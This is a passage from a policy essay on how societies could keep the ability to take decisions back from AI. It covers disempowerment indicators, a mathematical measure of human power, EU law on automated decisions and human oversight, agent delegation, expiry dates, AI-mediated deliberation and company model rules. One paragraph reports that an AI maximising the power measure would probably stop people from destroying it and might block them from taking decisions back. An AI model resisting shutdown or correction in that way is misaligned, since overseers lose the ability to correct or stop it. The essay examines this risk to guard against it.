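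The same principle counts against a vote for a permanent handover, since it would take away the political rights of the children it saved. A law that gave the AI the same decisions for ten years, and let later voters renew it, would save most of those lives without taking away those rights. If only a permanent handover could save the rest, a voter could accept the sixth premise, that losing self-government is a grave loss, and still vote for the AI, because the premise doesn't specify how many deaths would be worse.

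## Ways to keep the power to take decisions back

A law that hands decisions to an AI for ten years protects later voters only if they can still refuse to renew it. Researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed ways to keep that choice open, and each would weaken a different premise of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues, who suggest several of them, say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

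### Measuring the loss

Measurement could show how close a society is to the losses predicted in the second premise, though it can't prevent them. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. The last column gives one way each set of indicators could mislead.

| System | Proposed indicators | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of output, separate from labour and capital; share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes; unsupervised spending by AI | Companies may count a manager's signature as a human decision |
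| Culture | Share of popular content that people create; number and depth of relationships with AI | A person may write an article around an AI's ideas |
| State | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; effect of democratic processes on outcomes | Tax law baffled most people long before AI |

They would also watch for AI's use in lobbying, where economic power turns into political power.

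Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, but the argument depends on whether people could still change course. The effect of democratic processes comes closest to measuring that. By that measure, the votes on data centres would be a good sign, because residents got limits that rich companies opposed.

### A mathematical measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, calculate power from what a person can bring about. They list the outcomes a person might want and estimate the probability, *p*, that the person would reach each one by trying. With their preferred settings, and ignoring delays,

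power = log₂(*p₁*² + *p₂*² + …)

A reliable choice between two outcomes is worth one bit. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can count on.

| The person's situation | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Can pick any of eight outcomes for certain | 8 | 3 |
| Can pick either of two outcomes for certain | 2 | 1 |
| Can pick one of two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all | 1 | 0 |
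| Has no say in a draw among four equally likely outcomes | 0.25 | −2 |

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to pursue human power as a goal, so that the systems can help people without guessing what those people want. In their one experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a simulated person stuck behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way.

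One proposed measure of people's combined power adds up one divided by each person's sum of squares, and a lower total is better. Two people with two sure options each give a total of ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so the total exceeds 1 however many options the other gains, and the AI wouldn't make that trade. But this protection fails in larger groups. Three people with two options each give a total of 1.5. Taking away one person's choice to give the other two vast power would reduce the total to just over 1, which counts as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a general condition for this protection. Under that condition, protecting one person's last choice against gains by everyone else on Earth would require an aversion to inequality about 33 times as strong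 as in the original setting.

The measure also largely misses collective self-government, because it starts from individuals. Suppose 1,001 people vote on two plans, and the calculation treats everyone else's vote as a coin toss. Each voter then gets the plan they want about 51.3 per cent of the time, for a score of −0.93 bits. If a coin decided instead, each would score −1 bit. The election therefore seems to add almost nothing, although the voters together can guarantee either plan. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead measure what groups can achieve together, which is the kind of measure needed here.

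The measure also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters. A choice among eight breakfast cereals is worth three bits, while a choice between two governments is worth only one. Heitzig and Potham expect that they have missed some aspects of power, so they advise against having an AI fully maximise the measure. Their analysis suggests that such an AI would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because it couldn't help them afterwards. It might therefore block people who wanted to take their decisions back for good.

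### Limiting what people cede

The first premise is that people will hand over more and more important decisions, and legal limits would prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that restrict how independently AI may act in certain fields, or that bar it from owning assets or trading in some markets. Taxes on AI revenue could pay for people to keep working in important sectors. A country might, for example, require a human judge in every trial. That rule would be easy to enforce, but stopping judges from asking a chatbot for the verdict would be much harder.

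In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

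A company could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In effect, the court considered how much the score determined the outcome, not just the lender's formal authority to decide.

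The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that national governments appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise text. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the governments agreed their position on the data rules on 21 October. They still have to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, and Article 22 applies unchanged until then. But it protects individuals, such as someone whom a bank refuses a loan, so a town can't use it to challenge planning rules that an AI drafted.

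The EU's AI Act instead regulates the systems themselves. Under the current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, reject or reverse its output, and halt it safely. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though governments can waive this for police and border control.

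These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards were finished, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026).

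Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to reject an output, but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Human reviewers often miss errors, so a company could comply and still have ineffective oversight. Regulators could test how well oversight works by slipping known mistakes into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

### Delegating tasks to AI agents

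AI agents increasingly pass tasks to other agents, which makes it harder to know who is responsible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for such delegation. Whoever delegates a task should settle who has authority over it, who is responsible for it and who answers for the result.

The amount of review needed depends on the task. An agent that has earned little trust can write a mathematical proof, because a computer can check it, but open-ended research calls for a trusted agent or expensive human oversight. Irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, require tighter control over authority and stricter "liability firebreaks" than drafting an email does. These firebreaks are points in a chain of agents where responsibility can't simply pass to the next one. Managers should work out how many agents one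 person can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes, and assign fewer when the task is critical.

The original intention can also get lost in a long chain of agents, because agents tend to carry out any instruction that doesn't break a clear rule. If each of five agents has a 95 per cent chance of passing the intention on correctly, it survives the whole chain only 77 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to notice ambiguous requests and either challenge them or ask a person. But too many questions would train people to simply click "approve".

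The framework is a proposal and has no legal force. It also assesses tasks one at a time, but the loss of self-government can build up from many tasks that are each reversible. For example, an office could take back any one of a hundred tasks next week, but it could not take back all of them once it had dismissed the staff who used to do them.

### Expiry dates and practice without AI

MacAskill recommends making major commitments explicitly temporary, which would weaken the fifth premise, that the values of whoever holds power could last. If an AI's authority has an expiry date, it ends unless a majority renews it, so a divided parliament doesn't leave the AI in charge by default. In 2020, three American surveillance powers lapsed because Congress failed to renew them.

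Renewal can also become routine. Britain's income tax legally expires every year, yet Parliament has kept renewing it since 1842. That is harmless because Parliament could raise money in other ways, but a parliament with no alternative to an AI system would have to renew it even if it disliked the results.

The term must therefore be shorter than the time it takes to lose the ability to do the job without AI. Suppose 20 officials can do the job without AI, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, nobody replaces them, and the office needs at least eight to start again. After five years about 12 remain, so legislators can still vote to return the work to them. After ten years about seven remain, too few for legislators to have that choice.

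Regular practice can extend the time during which people are still able to take decisions back from AI. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping them, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite signals. A tax office could likewise work without AI for one week a year and record what went wrong. The exercise would also measure how well people manage when they take the work back, which most of Kulveit and colleagues' indicators do not.

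Practising without AI can harm patients. If AI support finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, as in the Swedish trial, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would miss about three more cancers in a week without it. A hospital could avoid most of this harm by having radiologists record their own verdict before they see the AI's. That preserves the skill of reading scans but doesn't test whether the hospital could cope if the system failed. Exercises in one office at a time don't fully test this either, because that office can still rely on neighbouring offices whose systems are running.

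### Deliberation with AI's help

Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen people's influence by making democratic processes faster and more representative, improving forecasting, and giving people AI representatives. These measures address the loss of judgment and authority in the second premise. AI representatives help less if large organisations have stronger AI.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator at Google DeepMind in several experiments with 5,734 participants in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the statement with the best predicted support, criticised it and received a revised version.

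Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' views also tended to move closer together. The successful statements gave weight to dissenters' criticism as well as the majority's position. An online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

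The preference was modest. Agreement also isn't always an improvement, because the AI didn't check facts and a group could unite around a mistake. The participants had no power to carry out what they agreed on. If many assemblies used the same AI mediator, whoever trained it could bias all of them slightly, and no single group would notice. Assemblies could guard against this by using human mediators for some groups and comparing the results.

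Better deliberation wouldn't restore citizens' leverage either, because a government that didn't need their work or taxes could ignore the assembly. Kulveit and colleagues add that giving citizens more direct control might not serve them well in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

### Rules that AI companies write

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Some of these rules would make it harder for power to gather in a small group, the outcome predicted in the fourth premise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), the document requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

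The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A model that refused could restore some of the protection once provided by officials who would have refused an unlawful order. Claude should also help people think for themselves and avoid encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

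OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In its 2025 versions, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how people use and shape AI, and rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

Anthropic can change Claude's constitution, and OpenAI can change its Model Spec. Outside reviewers and several Claude models commented on the constitution, and OpenAI has asked members of the public about the Model Spec, but no voter or legislature can veto a revision to either. The rules therefore protect the public better against a company's customers than against the company itself. Shany objects in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic explains little about how it uses the constitution in training or how its further guidelines rank against one another. Without this information, outsiders can't easily tell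 whether a change in the text would change the model.

Some models may also fall outside the published rules. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, argues that the constitution doesn't govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the American military. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The company's leaders made that decision, and their successors could reverse it.

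Perfect obedience to these rules would do little to stop people from gradually ceding decisions to AI. A council that asks an AI for a draft budget every year isn't seizing power, and its members might well endorse their reliance on the AI if they reflected on it, as each of the hundred agencies would have.

### What one country can do alone

The main objection to most limits is that those who adopt them may lose to those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They note that the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it. If only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think the limits' success will depend on international coordination.

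But the proposals differ greatly in how much output they cost. A yearly exercise that reduces output by 1 per cent leaves a country 1 per cent poorer than its rival after 30 years, if both otherwise grow at the same rate. A ban that reduces the country's growth from 3 per cent a year to 2 leaves it about 25 per cent poorer over the same period.

| Proposal | Risk of acting alone | Need for international agreement |
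|---|---|---|
| Indicators, expiry dates, practice and deliberation | Small, mostly staff time | None |
| Human decisions and oversight in domestic services | Slower or dearer services | Little |
| Closing an exporting industry to autonomous AI | Lost trade and slower growth | Considerable |
| Strict rules for a company's own models | Customers leave for rivals | National law may be enough, unless rivals are abroad |
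| Human control of weapons | Military defeat | Essential among rivals |

A government with a large market can impose oversight without a treaty because its rules also bind foreign suppliers. The AI Act covers any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, so an American firm can't undercut a European one there by leaving out the stop button. But the EU postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus, which Rijo traces to a campaign for competitiveness that followed Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy. So fear of falling behind can delay even a limit that a government can enforce alone.

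Weapons are the hardest case, because rival governments can't easily confirm what each other's software does. Inspectors can count missiles, but after they leave, an army could switch a drone from human to automatic control with a software update. Until rivals can verify a promise to keep humans in control, a government could still set expiry dates on its own forces' use of automatic control and have them practise operating without it. It could also keep enough trained people to return to human control if an agreement became possible.
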